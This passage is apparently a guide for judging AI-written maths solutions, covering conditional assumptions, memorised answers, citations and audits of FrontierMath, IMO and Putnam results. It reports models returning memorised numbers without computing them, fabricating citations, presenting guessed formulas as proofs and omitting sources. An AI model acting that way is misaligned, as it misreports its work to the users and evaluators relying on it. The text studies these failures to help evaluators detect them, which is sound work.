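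Different conjectures can share a name. *Pair Correlation Conjecture for the Zeros of Artin L-functions I* (2026) assumes "Artin's conjecture", which here refers to the conjecture that certain functions called Artin L-functions have no poles. The paper also assumes a bound on the number of zeros away from the central line, and it states both assumptions in full. A judge should expect a model to state its assumptions just as precisely.

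Some assumptions enter through software. PARI/GP, a widely used number theory program, can compute class groups quickly by a method that depends on the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH), and the user has to run a separate step to certify the result. A model that copies the uncertified output into its solution may give an answer that is conditional on GRH without stating that assumption.

A result can sometimes be proved unconditionally with the help of an unproved conjecture. Erich Hecke showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for certain L-functions, the class numbers of imaginary quadratic fields tend to infinity as the absolute value of the discriminant grows. Heilbronn showed in 1934 that the same is true if the hypothesis fails for any of those functions. Since one of the two cases must hold, the result doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

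### Conjectures whose status changed in 2026

A judge can't rely on memory or an old textbook to decide whether a solution has assumed something unproved. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the release also proves GRH for Dirichlet L-functions, variants of the zeta function used to study primes by their remainders.

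Some conditional answers became theorems as a result. Eric Bach had shown that, if GRH holds for Dirichlet L-functions, any number n that passes a standard primality test for every base up to 2(ln n)² is prime. For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 bases. If a model ran the test for all of them before November 2026 and the number passed, it had a proof conditional on GRH, and the same computation is now a full proof.

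Hooley's theorem is not among them, because it needs GRH for the fields Kq. On 29 November, Axiom Math (2026) extended Alpöge's method to totally real fields and CM fields in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. A totally real field has only real embeddings in the complex numbers, and a CM field comes from a totally real one by adding a square root that is never real. For g = 2, the field K₃ is not totally real, because it contains non-real numbers. It is not CM either, because adding a single square root can produce it only from a field generated by one cube root of 2, and no such field is totally real, since x³ = 2 has only one real solution. For the same reason, Axiom Math's theorem doesn't cover Kq for larger odd q.

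| Statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved |
| GRH for Dirichlet L-functions | Proved |
| GRH for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real and CM fields | Proved, using three published theorems |
| GRH for the fields in Hooley's proof | Not covered by these results |
| GRH over function fields | Proved by André Weil in the 1940s |

The last row concerns fields built from polynomials over a finite field instead of from the rationals. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) uses Weil's theorem to prove results for these fields unconditionally, although the corresponding results over the rationals assume GRH. A judge who marked every use of GRH as an unproved assumption would be wrong about such a solution.

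Weaker results do cover every number field. OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 that neither the Riemann zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that many other results no longer need an assumption as a result. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, extended this kind of result to all number fields, with a bound just below 1. Liu (2026), in *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions*, lowered the bound to about 0.8749.

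That is still not enough for Hooley's argument. If zeros can have real parts up to 0.875, the error for each q is about x^0.875 instead of √x, so the estimates can be added only for q up to about x^0.125. For q between x^0.125 and √x, the remaining method is to count every prime p for which q divides p − 1. The sum of 1/q over the primes in that range is about 1.39, so the bound is larger than the total number of primes up to x.

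There may be another way to prove Artin's conjecture. Liu cites an OpenAI manuscript of 4 October 2026, *Primitive roots for every admissible integer base*, and Thorner credits recent work on the conjecture with the first zero-free half-plane for certain number fields. In the same month, Johnston and Naik still described the conjecture as unproved without assumptions. Anyone judging an answer for the base-5 density would need to check the manuscript's main theorem, because a proof that 5 is a primitive root for infinitely many primes does not necessarily establish the density of those primes.

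Other conjectures turned out to be false. Mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) mention the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, which equates an algebraic and a geometric notion of a group's dimension, and the Borel conjecture in dimension 4. A theorem that assumes a false conjecture is still a valid implication, but it no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion.

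The quality of the evidence also varies. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs within days of OpenAI's October release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks which results have Lean proofs and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others could have issues. Its list includes the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists have often assumed to prove that an approximation algorithm is the best possible. In November, in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) welcomed Alpöge's proof but was sceptical about a separate proof of GRH announced the same day on another mathematician's blog.

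When a solution depends on a conjecture, the judge should identify the exact version it uses and look for a proof, preferably a computer-checked one. Even a correct proof can have an incomplete explanation. For example, Rubinstein's readable guide to the Riemann hypothesis is a working draft that depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses, so a solution that needs the theorem should cite the Lean proof.

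## Recognising the problem as a known result

A solver who recognises a problem may be using a proved theorem rather than a conjecture, and citing that theorem can be a complete derivation. But the solver may have remembered only a number, or a theorem that doesn't quite apply.

### Three forms of recall

If ten people sit at a round table, there are 42 ways for them all to shake hands at once in five pairs without crossing arms. A model that saw this puzzle in training can answer 42 from memory, in a solution that doesn't prove the answer is correct.

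A model may instead match the problem to a known theorem. Going round the table from a fixed seat, it can write an opening bracket for the first person in each pair and a closing bracket for the second. The arrangements without crossings then correspond one-to-one with the balanced strings of brackets. By a standard theorem, n pairs of brackets form C(2n, n)/(n + 1) balanced strings, which is 252/6 = 42 for n = 5. This is a derivation if the model justifies the correspondence, checks the theorem's conditions and cites it correctly.

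The model may also reuse the answer to a similar problem without checking that the conditions still hold. Ten people around a table can all shake hands in pairs, without crossing arms, in 42 ways. If people may keep their hands down, there are 2188 ways, and a model that answers 42 is wrong. A reused answer can also be right by luck. The density of primes predicted by Artin's conjecture is the same for base 10 as for base 2, so a solver who reuses the base 2 value for base 10 is correct, but the same step fails for base 5 because the predicted density is different.

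There is evidence that models remember answers without their derivations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) tested three models on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. Some of the models' programs returned a fixed number without calculating it. These numbers matched the published answer 44.3% of the time for problems 1 to 100, which people discuss widely online, but only 0.1% of the time from problem 401 onwards.

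The evidence for carried-over answers is less direct, because it comes from reading solutions. *EEFSUVA* (2025), which introduces an olympiad benchmark, reports that when a problem resembled one from an IMO shortlist, the model seemed to reuse the structure of the familiar answer and proceed as if the two problems were the same.

### Sources that the problem's author did not know

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a preliminary analysis suggests that the model found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. Citing the preprint is a legitimate shortcut if its theorem covers the problem, but a judge would still need to check the theorem's proof, because a preprint may not have been peer reviewed.

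Problem authors can even overlook their own work. Epoch AI describes a contributor who believed the formula behind his problem had never appeared in the literature. An AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

Web search may make such discoveries more common. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled the results of several systems on 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. In 16 runs, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs, although its average score per run was slightly higher (29% versus 27%). Epoch AI's explanation is that only ChatGPT Agent had web search, which helps with problems that require adapting obscure knowledge.

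The comparison can't isolate the effect of search, because the systems also differed in other ways. Deep Think, one of the systems compared, also had a search tool, according to Epoch AI's own evaluation. It was run only once and solved two problems that no other system had solved.

### False and missing citations

The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried Deep Think on eight problems from his own research. Epoch AI reports that in six of these conversations the model cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed results. In one, it claimed that two of Ivanisvili's collaborators had found a counterexample to a conjecture. GPT-5 Pro's citations on the same problems were substantially better. Another mathematician, Dan Romik, found Deep Think's references accurate in two tasks. One reference was to a recent paper he had not known about.

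Eight conversations with a 2025 model show why a judge has to open the cited source, though they don't give a reliable error rate. A wrong citation can accompany a true formula, as in the stack-sorting problem, but it can also hide a false claim. On Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, Deep Think often fabricated citations to justify properties that the functions do not have.

Models can also reproduce published arguments from their training data without identifying the source, a risk that Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call "subconscious plagiarism" in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 groups of manuscripts from OpenAI's October 2026 release and lists "rediscovery without citation" as a recurring pattern, though this assessment is provisional because it relies on AI readings of the manuscripts. A missing citation affects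 only the claim of novelty if the proof is complete, but the derivation has a gap if a step depends on an uncited theorem.

### From reproducing a solution to recombining techniques

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists several facts that announcements of AI results often leave out, including how far earlier literature has contaminated the problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe this contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature and therefore in its training data. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research-level mathematics.

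Published solutions can be hard to find. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Bloom collects on a website. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" on this site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of these problems. Feng and colleagues used Gemini to examine 700 problems listed as open and settled 13. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, and the other five solutions seem to be new.

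An AI system solved Erdős Problem 728. A forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one to this problem and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that no search can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist.

Adamczewski and Bloom use only problems with no known solution as of August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorised a solution. The model may still need only a small change to an existing method to solve one of these problems.

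The spectrum measures novelty, which is separate from validity. A correct proof copied from a textbook is a derivation, though it is little evidence of whether the model could have found the proof itself. If a model combines techniques in an original way but leaves a step unproved, it has not produced a derivation.

### Altered versions of a problem

One way to test for recall is to change the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that has memorised an answer may keep giving it after a small edit that changes the problem's meaning, and may fail when the same problem is reworded. A model that works out the answer should adapt to the edit and still solve the reworded problem.

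Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, applied this test to the Putnam Competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates. One problem is to count the grid points with coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral path. The answer is 10,053, and it becomes 23,398 when the upper limit changes to 4680. A model that still answered 10,053 would almost certainly be repeating a memorised answer. But both answers equal 5N − 2, where N is the upper limit, so a model that had memorised this formula from a published solution would pass the test without deriving anything.

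Gulati and colleagues made variations of 100 problems. The number of correct answers fell from 51 to 43 for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, from 30 to 22 for GPT-4o and from 28 to 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their abstract gives a drop of 19.6 percentage points for o1-preview, which these paired scores do not support. In 63 of the variations, only the variable names and wording change, so a memorised answer is still correct.

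To simulate memorisation, they also trained a model on the original problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on those problems and from 12% to 33% on the variations, so the gap grew from 11 points to 47. A gap that large is strong evidence of memorised answers, but one of eight points is much harder to interpret.

A drop in accuracy may only mean that the altered problem is harder. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made variants of 1,051 Putnam problems. Replacing variable names with meaningless strings of letters lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 51.5% to 46.8%. Changing the mathematical setting while keeping the plan of the proof lowered it to 38.6%. On 76 pairs of this second type, the accuracy of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 56.6% to 32.9%.

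For example, one original problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made from a cylinder and two cones. The optimal ratio of height to radius is 2/√5. The variant has a single, shorter cone, and the ratio becomes a root of a cubic equation, about 1.552. A model could solve the first problem by deriving the answer, not recalling it, and still fail the second because the algebra is harder.

Hao and colleagues had a language model compare the difficulty of each variant with that of its original, without seeing any test results. It judged 487 variants harder, 27 easier and 537 equally hard. Across 18 models, the average drop on the equally hard pairs was 3.4 points, while the median drop on all pairs was 10.3. Hao and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is carrying a proof plan into a changed setting, which is different from remembering a stored answer.

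A more informative measure is how often a model gives the old answer to the new problem. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and counts answers that would be correct under the ordinary rules. Even Qwen2.5 32B, one of the larger models tested, gave such answers more often than chance.

Another option is to keep the mathematics fixed and change only the text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) does this because changing the numbers also changes a problem's constraints. Hao and colleagues report that frontier models handled the changes well. This makes it less likely that the models depended on the exact wording, but they could still have recognised the problems and recalled the answers.

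### Withholding answers and removing search

Epoch AI can also look for memorised answers by comparing a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. In Tier 4, where OpenAI also lacks the second group's problem statements, the model solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Neither difference is statistically significant. With only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1 to 3 and 20 in Tier 4, the comparison could miss a modest advantage. It also can't detect the use of published theorems, which are available for both groups.

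Testing the same model on the same problems with and without web search shows how much it depends on looking things up. In FrontierMath Erdős, models have no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Adamczewski and Bloom report that this collection made no difference to accuracy on OEIS Open, another benchmark of unsolved problems. The result may not hold for problems that a published theorem already settles.

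Even without search, a recent model could get a correct answer from the 2011 preprint, which is old enough to be in its training data. If search is on and the developer provides a log, a judge can at least see which sources the model opened.

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter experiment, which he calls the "AlphaZero Test". As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it, a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using advanced geometry. Success would rule out recall of Deligne's proof, but the test measures discovery from scratch and doesn't help a judge assess an ordinary solution that cites a theorem.

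### Asking for the theorem's conditions

A judge can often assess a single solution by asking the model for the exact statement of the theorem, its source and a check of each condition. The judge then has to open the source and compare the two statements. For the handshake problem, the judge could ask where the argument uses the fact that everyone shakes hands. This fact is used in the translation into brackets, because each person becomes a bracket and each bracket needs a partner.

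A good answer can supply a derivation that the original solution lacked, but it doesn't show how the model first found the number, because the model may have looked for a suitable theorem only after the judge asked. The model may also invent or misquote a condition, just as it may invent a source.

The judge can test this further by changing the problem so that one condition fails, for example by letting people keep their hands down. If the model still answers 42, it probably did not check that condition in the original problem either.

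## Reading solutions by hand and what mathematicians found

A single solution may fit a formula to small cases, cite a theorem and assume that an arrangement is symmetric. A judge therefore has to find every claim that the answer depends on and decide what supports each one.

### How to read a solution

The judge should first collect the write-up, the log of any programs the model ran, and the reasoning trace if the developer releases it. Anyone can practise on FrontierMath's public problems, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* links to logs of model runs on them.

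The benchmark's rules help in reading these logs. The Python tool keeps nothing from one call to the next, so every program in the log is self-contained and the judge can rerun it separately. The tool returns only what a program prints, so if the solution mentions a computed value that no program printed, the model got it some other way. A model that has used 660,000 tokens (word fragments) has to submit an answer in its next message, and that answer may be a forced guess. The submission is itself a short program without comments, which the grader runs to get the answer, so a model can earn the point for a number that appears nowhere in its log.

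The judge reads the solution from the top and marks the last statement that it has proved. The judge then works backwards from the final answer to that point, listing each claim the answer needs and assigning it one of four labels.

| Label | What the judge has to confirm |
|---|---|
| Proved | Every step follows, in every case that the answer needs |
| Cited | The source contains the statement, and its conditions hold here |
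| Computed | The program is correct, and it covers every case or a theorem covers the rest |
| Assumed | Nothing supports the claim except plausibility or examples |

A rule that the model checked up to n = 8 and then used at n = 2025 counts as assumed, however well it fitted the checked cases. For each assumed claim, the judge should look for a counterexample and, if none turns up, ask the model for a proof. The judge should then record the weakest claim and whether the weakness was acknowledged in the solution, keeping the original solution separate from anything the model added on request.

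It helps to do all this before learning whether the answer matches the stored one, because a known match makes gaps look harmless. The stored answer can also be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Several models had earlier given the right answer to the public stack-sorting problem as written, but its wording contained an error.

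### A worked audit

The 2025 AIME, an American contest for secondary-school students, includes a problem short enough to check in full. The task is to rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° counterclockwise about the origin and find the point in the fourth quadrant where the new curve meets the original.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* gives a short solution that a clever human might find. Rotating this parabola has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x, so it is enough to find where that line meets the parabola, which is where x² + √3x − 4 = 0. The positive root gives x = (√19 − √3)/2 and y = (3 − √57)/2, or about (1.313, −2.275), which is the right answer.

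| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rotation has the same effect as the reflection | Assumed, but easy to prove | The parabola is its own mirror image in the y-axis, and reflecting in the y-axis and then in a line 30° further round is a 60° rotation |
| A point where the line meets the parabola lies on both curves | Proved | Reflection does not move points on the line |
| The curves meet nowhere else in the fourth quadrant | Assumed | The solution says only that finding the point on the line is enough |
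| The point is about (1.313, −2.275) | Computed | The quadratic formula gives it exactly |

The weakest claim is that there is no other meeting point in the quadrant. Two curves that mirror each other can also cross away from the mirror line, and these two do. Grok 4 and other models solved the problem by a longer method that finds every crossing. They worked out the equation of the rotated curve and substituted y = x² − 4, which gives

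3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

The left side factors as (x² + √3x − 4)(3x² − √3x − 10). The second factor gives two more crossings, at about (2.137, 0.567) and (−1.560, −1.567). Neither is in the fourth quadrant, so the claim is true and the short solution is a derivation with repairable gaps. A lenient judge might not require this check, because the phrase "the point" in the problem implies that there is only one. But if the problem had asked how many times the curves meet, the same reasoning would have given two instead of four.

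In harder problems the assumed claims are often false, and one example may be enough to refute several of them. Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO requires that, for all rational x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x) + y = f(x + f(y)), or x + f(y) = f(f(x) + y).

Epoch AI reports that nine of Deep Think's ten attempts contained the claim that f(r) + f(−r) is always 0. Some attempts also included attempted proofs that f(f(x)) = x, or that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x is a counterexample to all three claims. It meets the condition because the left equation holds when the fractional part of x is at least that of y, and the right equation holds when it is at most that of y. But f(1/2) = −1/2 and f(−1/2) = −3/2, which add up to −2. Also, f(f(1/2)) is −3/2 instead of 1/2, and f(1/2) + f(1/2) is −1, while f(1) is 1.

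### What the authors of FrontierMath problems found

The first published remarks on how models solved FrontierMath problems came from Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, soon after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. He wrote that most Tier 3 "solutions" he had seen, and many in Tier 2, came from heuristic shortcuts. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes the remark, and its author asked Glazer what he meant but had not heard back. Glazer's harsher judgement, on Tier 3, covers few solutions, because Tier 3 problems made up only about a tenth of those that models had solved.

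More specific reviews followed in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI published comments from the mathematicians who wrote five of those 15. Jay Pantone, who wrote two, judged both solutions valid even though they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Ken Ono was generally favourable about the solution to his problem but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Dan Romik was impressed. Joel Hass suggested a harder version of his problem, and the model solved that too.

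Hass's follow-up makes a lucky guess unlikely, but a heuristic that works for a whole family of problems would also have passed it. The comments by Pantone and Ono leave a similar doubt, because the numerical shortcuts may or may not have been justified by a theorem, and an explanation that lacks rigour may omit a routine step or the central one. Epoch AI's short account doesn't describe the steps, so outside readers can't apply the four labels to them.

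A mathematician who wrote one of the unsolved problems thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to attempt that proof when he met the same problem in his own research, and he thinks the attempt might show a model that the truth is more subtle. In this case, skipping the proof leaves the model with a wrong answer as well as an incomplete derivation.

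The October 2025 results for Deep Think include a clearer case of a model following the intended argument. Deep Think solved a Tier 4 problem by Jonathan Novak that no other developer's model had solved, and Novak told Epoch AI that its approach was "identical to what I had in mind". He also said the problem belongs to a large class of limits in random matrix theory that people can compute by essentially the same argument, so the model may have already learned the method.

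Romik tested Deep Think on two problems he had written in the style of Tier 4. It solved one by recognising which known techniques were relevant and applying them heuristically. It failed on the other, which he thought needed more original thinking, although the older o3-mini had solved it. But when Romik asked Deep Think to prove a lemma in number theory, it gave a correct proof and explained how the conclusion would change under weaker assumptions. It may have solved the first problem heuristically partly because the task asked for a number, not a proof.

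### Solutions that prove a different statement

A judge who identifies the last statement a solution proves may find that it resembles the required one but is weaker. xAI, the developer of Grok 4 Heavy, gave Epoch AI the model's top-rated solutions to the two hardest problems of the 2025 USAMO, a proof contest about as hard as the IMO. In one problem, a player marks infinitely many points in the plane as cities. Epoch AI's reviewer found that the solution used an inference valid only for finitely many cities. Such errors are easy to miss because many familiar facts depend on finiteness. For example, a finite list of distances always has a smallest entry, but the distances in an infinite list may keep shrinking without reaching a minimum.

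The other problem asks for a proof that n people can divide m whole cupcakes so that everyone is satisfied, under a condition on their preferences. Grok 4 Heavy misapplied a theorem from geometry and proved only that a suitable division exists if the cupcakes can be cut. That doesn't prove the claim for whole cupcakes, because two people who would each be content with half of a single cupcake can both be satisfied only if it is cut.

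The reviewer did not know whether the cupcake proof could be repaired. xAI's own grading had sometimes given the model 5 or 6 points out of 7 on these two problems, and the reviewer was inclined to mark the cupcake solution more harshly. xAI paid for this evaluation and Google paid for the Deep Think evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control of both.

### Eleven attempts at one Tier 4 problem

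*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* is the most detailed published audit of a Tier 4 problem. Bartosz Naskręcki wrote both the paper and the problem, in which solvers have to add up a quantity for every member of a family of algebraic objects and give the exact total, a large integer. The official solution has seven steps, starting with finding a simpler structure inside the objects and ending with a symmetry that cancels much of the calculation.

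Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Epoch AI's reports on eleven independent attempts by one model. He doesn't name the model, but Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 was the first to solve his problem, in one of ten extra runs, so these are probably the same attempts. Each attempt scored one point for every step it found in full and half a point for every step it found in part. One attempt found all seven steps and gave the right answer. The other ten scored between 0.5 and 4.5, and all gave wrong answers.

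| What the model submitted | Attempts | Correct | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program to compute the answer | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| A guess from numerical data | 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

These averages come from the individual scores. The study gives 3.4 for the programs, which leaves out the successful attempt, and 0.5 for the zeros, which doesn't match the scores it lists. Its claim that attempts with programs scored 5.7 times as high as the others is too strong, because the listed scores give a factor of four.

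The three numerical guesses were too high by 6.4%, 6.5% and 6.8%. A judge who saw only these attempts might take their close agreement as confirmation, but they probably shared a mistake in estimating how many objects satisfied the constraints. Repeating a run protects against random slips but not against an error that the model makes every time. The two zeros came from a different mistake, in which the model concluded that there was nothing to count because one component of the answer vanishes.

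The correct attempt is hard to classify. Naskręcki writes that the model reached the answer through a program, not an analytic derivation. The model could not run that program for the value in the question, so it submitted the code as "our best guess". Unlike the numerical guesses, however, this attempt found all seven steps of the official solution. The model gets credit for finding a step whether or not it proves it, so full marks don't show that the claims used in the program were proved. A judge would still have to ask for a proof of each step.

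The model's own doubts would not have helped the judge decide. It expressed considerable uncertainty in all eleven attempts, including the correct one.

### What traces and reviewers can miss

Transcripts of the ten failed attempts run from 1,909 to 3,235 lines each. Glazer, who had the traces from a high-scoring run of o3-mini in early 2025, also described those as extremely long. The model caught its own errors fairly well in an internal dialogue and backtracked until it found a path it was confident in. A judge reading such a trace should list claims only from the path that leads to the submitted answer, since the model may have abandoned the rest, and should not treat the model's confidence in that path as proof.

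Few people can read FrontierMath traces, because the traces would reveal private problems. Epoch AI planned to survey the problems' authors about the o3-mini traces and publish their comments. Outsiders would then have expert opinions but no way to check them. The scores can't replace those opinions. In a contest on 23 FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22% and human teams averaged 19%, but Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* notes that this result doesn't show whether the model was just guessing.

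Developers may also replace a trace with a summary. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's October 2026 release came with the prompts and an account of the model's attempts. OpenAI called these accounts reasoning traces, but they are compressed summaries, which can omit failed fits and discarded candidates.

The length of a write-up is a poor guide to the work behind it, because a model may leave out a derivation it found or write several pages without one. When the independent evaluator MathArena tested Grok 4 on the 2025 IMO, most of the model's responses stated a final answer without justification. A prompt that xAI had used in training produced longer responses that looked more like proofs. Epoch AI reports total scores of 12% and 21% for the two runs, and no solution earned more than 3 points out of 7.

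Even a complete proof doesn't show how the model found its answer, as the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula for π illustrates. A judge who only wants to know whether the answer is established can ignore this, but it matters to anyone predicting whether the model will succeed on a similar problem where a proof is hard to find afterwards.

Authors are well placed to review solutions to their own problems because they know where the difficulty lies. But when a solution follows the argument they intended, they may fill in a missing step from memory. MathArena reduces some of this bias by using outside graders who follow a fixed rubric and don't know which model wrote each solution. None of the FrontierMath reviews had these safeguards. The reviews also cover only the handful of solutions that Epoch AI chose to report, too few to estimate how often a correct answer lacks a derivation.

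Reading more solutions carefully would be expensive. For a 2026 test of four AI systems on problems from many areas of mathematics, the organisers paid expert graders and brought them to Harvard for two days of intensive review. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, one organiser, Williams, calls grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more.

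## Detecting shortcuts with tests and automated judges

Mathematicians can read only a small share of the solutions that models produce, so evaluators also use automated methods. They can ask another language model to judge a solution, or change the task and see whether the model still answers correctly. The strictest check is a proof in Lean, if the formal statement matches the question.

### Model judges that look for shortcuts

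Ren and colleagues built a panel of model judges to measure how often solvers use what they call solution hacking. The easy problems came from SciBench and the lowest levels of MATH-500, the contest problems from IMO-Bench, PHYBench and SciOlympiad, and the hardest from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-written questions. Eleven models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered the contest and HLE problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

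A correct solution counts as a hack if a shortcut replaces a step the problem is meant to test, avoids the tested skill rather than using it differently, and leaves the answer without independent support. One problem asks for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model wrote that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. It gave no argument that a longer tour is impossible.

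Each judge receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. It analyses the essential steps, gives a verdict and a category, and quotes or describes the decisive step. The panel consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and the majority decides. No model judges its own solutions, so a solution written by a panel member counts as flagged only if both other members flag it.

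The judges accept declared estimates and standard approximations, but they usually count other shortcuts as hacks even when the solution admits them. For example, a solution that openly assumes "the key inequality holds for general n" counts as a hack because it skips the required work. The panel's hack rates therefore include both admitted guesses and guesses presented as proofs.

#### Agreement with experts

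To test the panel, 21 specialists labelled 300 solutions, one specialist per solution, without seeing any model's verdict. The panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time overall and 79.6% of the time in mathematics. In the 293 solutions covered by the published error counts, the panel missed 40 of the 103 hacks the specialists found and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions. A judge that called every solution clean would have agreed with the specialists 65% of the time, so the panel is useful for choosing which solutions to read but not for deciding a single case.

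Some misses happen because a judge accepts a claim it could have checked. One solution included a claim that exhaustive checking had confirmed a certain number was prime, and an early version of the model judge accepted this. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

Ren and colleagues treat the panel's rates as lower bounds because its misses outnumbered its wrong flags. With the same error rates, however, wrong flags would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. The error rates also vary with difficulty, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. The panel's rates are therefore safer to read as rough estimates.

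#### The rates found

In mathematics, the panel flagged 0.5% of solutions to easy problems, 38.3% for contest problems and 41.3% for HLE. Ren and colleagues give an overall rate of 33.2% for contest and HLE problems in all three subjects, which equals the average for the six models they tested first. The average for all eleven is 28.6%. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. To estimate how many credited answers came from shortcuts, an evaluator needs the share of correct answers that the panel flagged:

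| Model | Answer accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest answer accuracy, but it falls to third place once flagged answers lose their credit.

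The last column does not measure proof accuracy, because the panel's standard counts some proved answers as hacks, such as the six consecutive primes found by a local search, and doesn't penalise every ordinary error in a solution. The correctness check also accepts any number within 5% of the reference answer, so it would accept the heuristic count of twin primes below 10⁸.

Among the mathematics hacks, the judges classified 44% as guessed formulas, 25% as guessed answers, 9% as numerical searches and 8% as patterns extended from small cases. These shares are less reliable than the verdicts, because when an early model judge and an expert both flagged a solution, they chose the same category only 48% of the time.

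#### Better instructions for judges and solvers

Checking each step for errors is not enough, because a numerical search can run without a mistake and still prove nothing. Ren and colleagues gave a step-by-step error checker 226 solutions with correct answers. It passed 14.7% of the hacks and flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gives the judge a more useful instruction, which is to write down what the problem requires and what the proof proves, then compare them. The instruction's list of gaps includes a proof that works only for special cases but is presented as general.

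A detailed rubric also helps. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena used three model judges to grade proofs from the 2026 USAMO. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs scored 47.0% after human review. The judge GPT-5.4 had given them the same score, but the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had given them 66.1%. Combining the three judges' scores, usually by taking the lowest, gave 46.4%. The human reviewers could read the judges' explanations, so the human scores were not fully independent of the judges' scores.

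An evaluator can also give the solver stricter instructions. Ren and colleagues tried four prompts on the three models from their panel, each of which allowed the model to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. These are the results for mathematics:

| Instruction | Answer accuracy | All solutions flagged | Correct and not flagged | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
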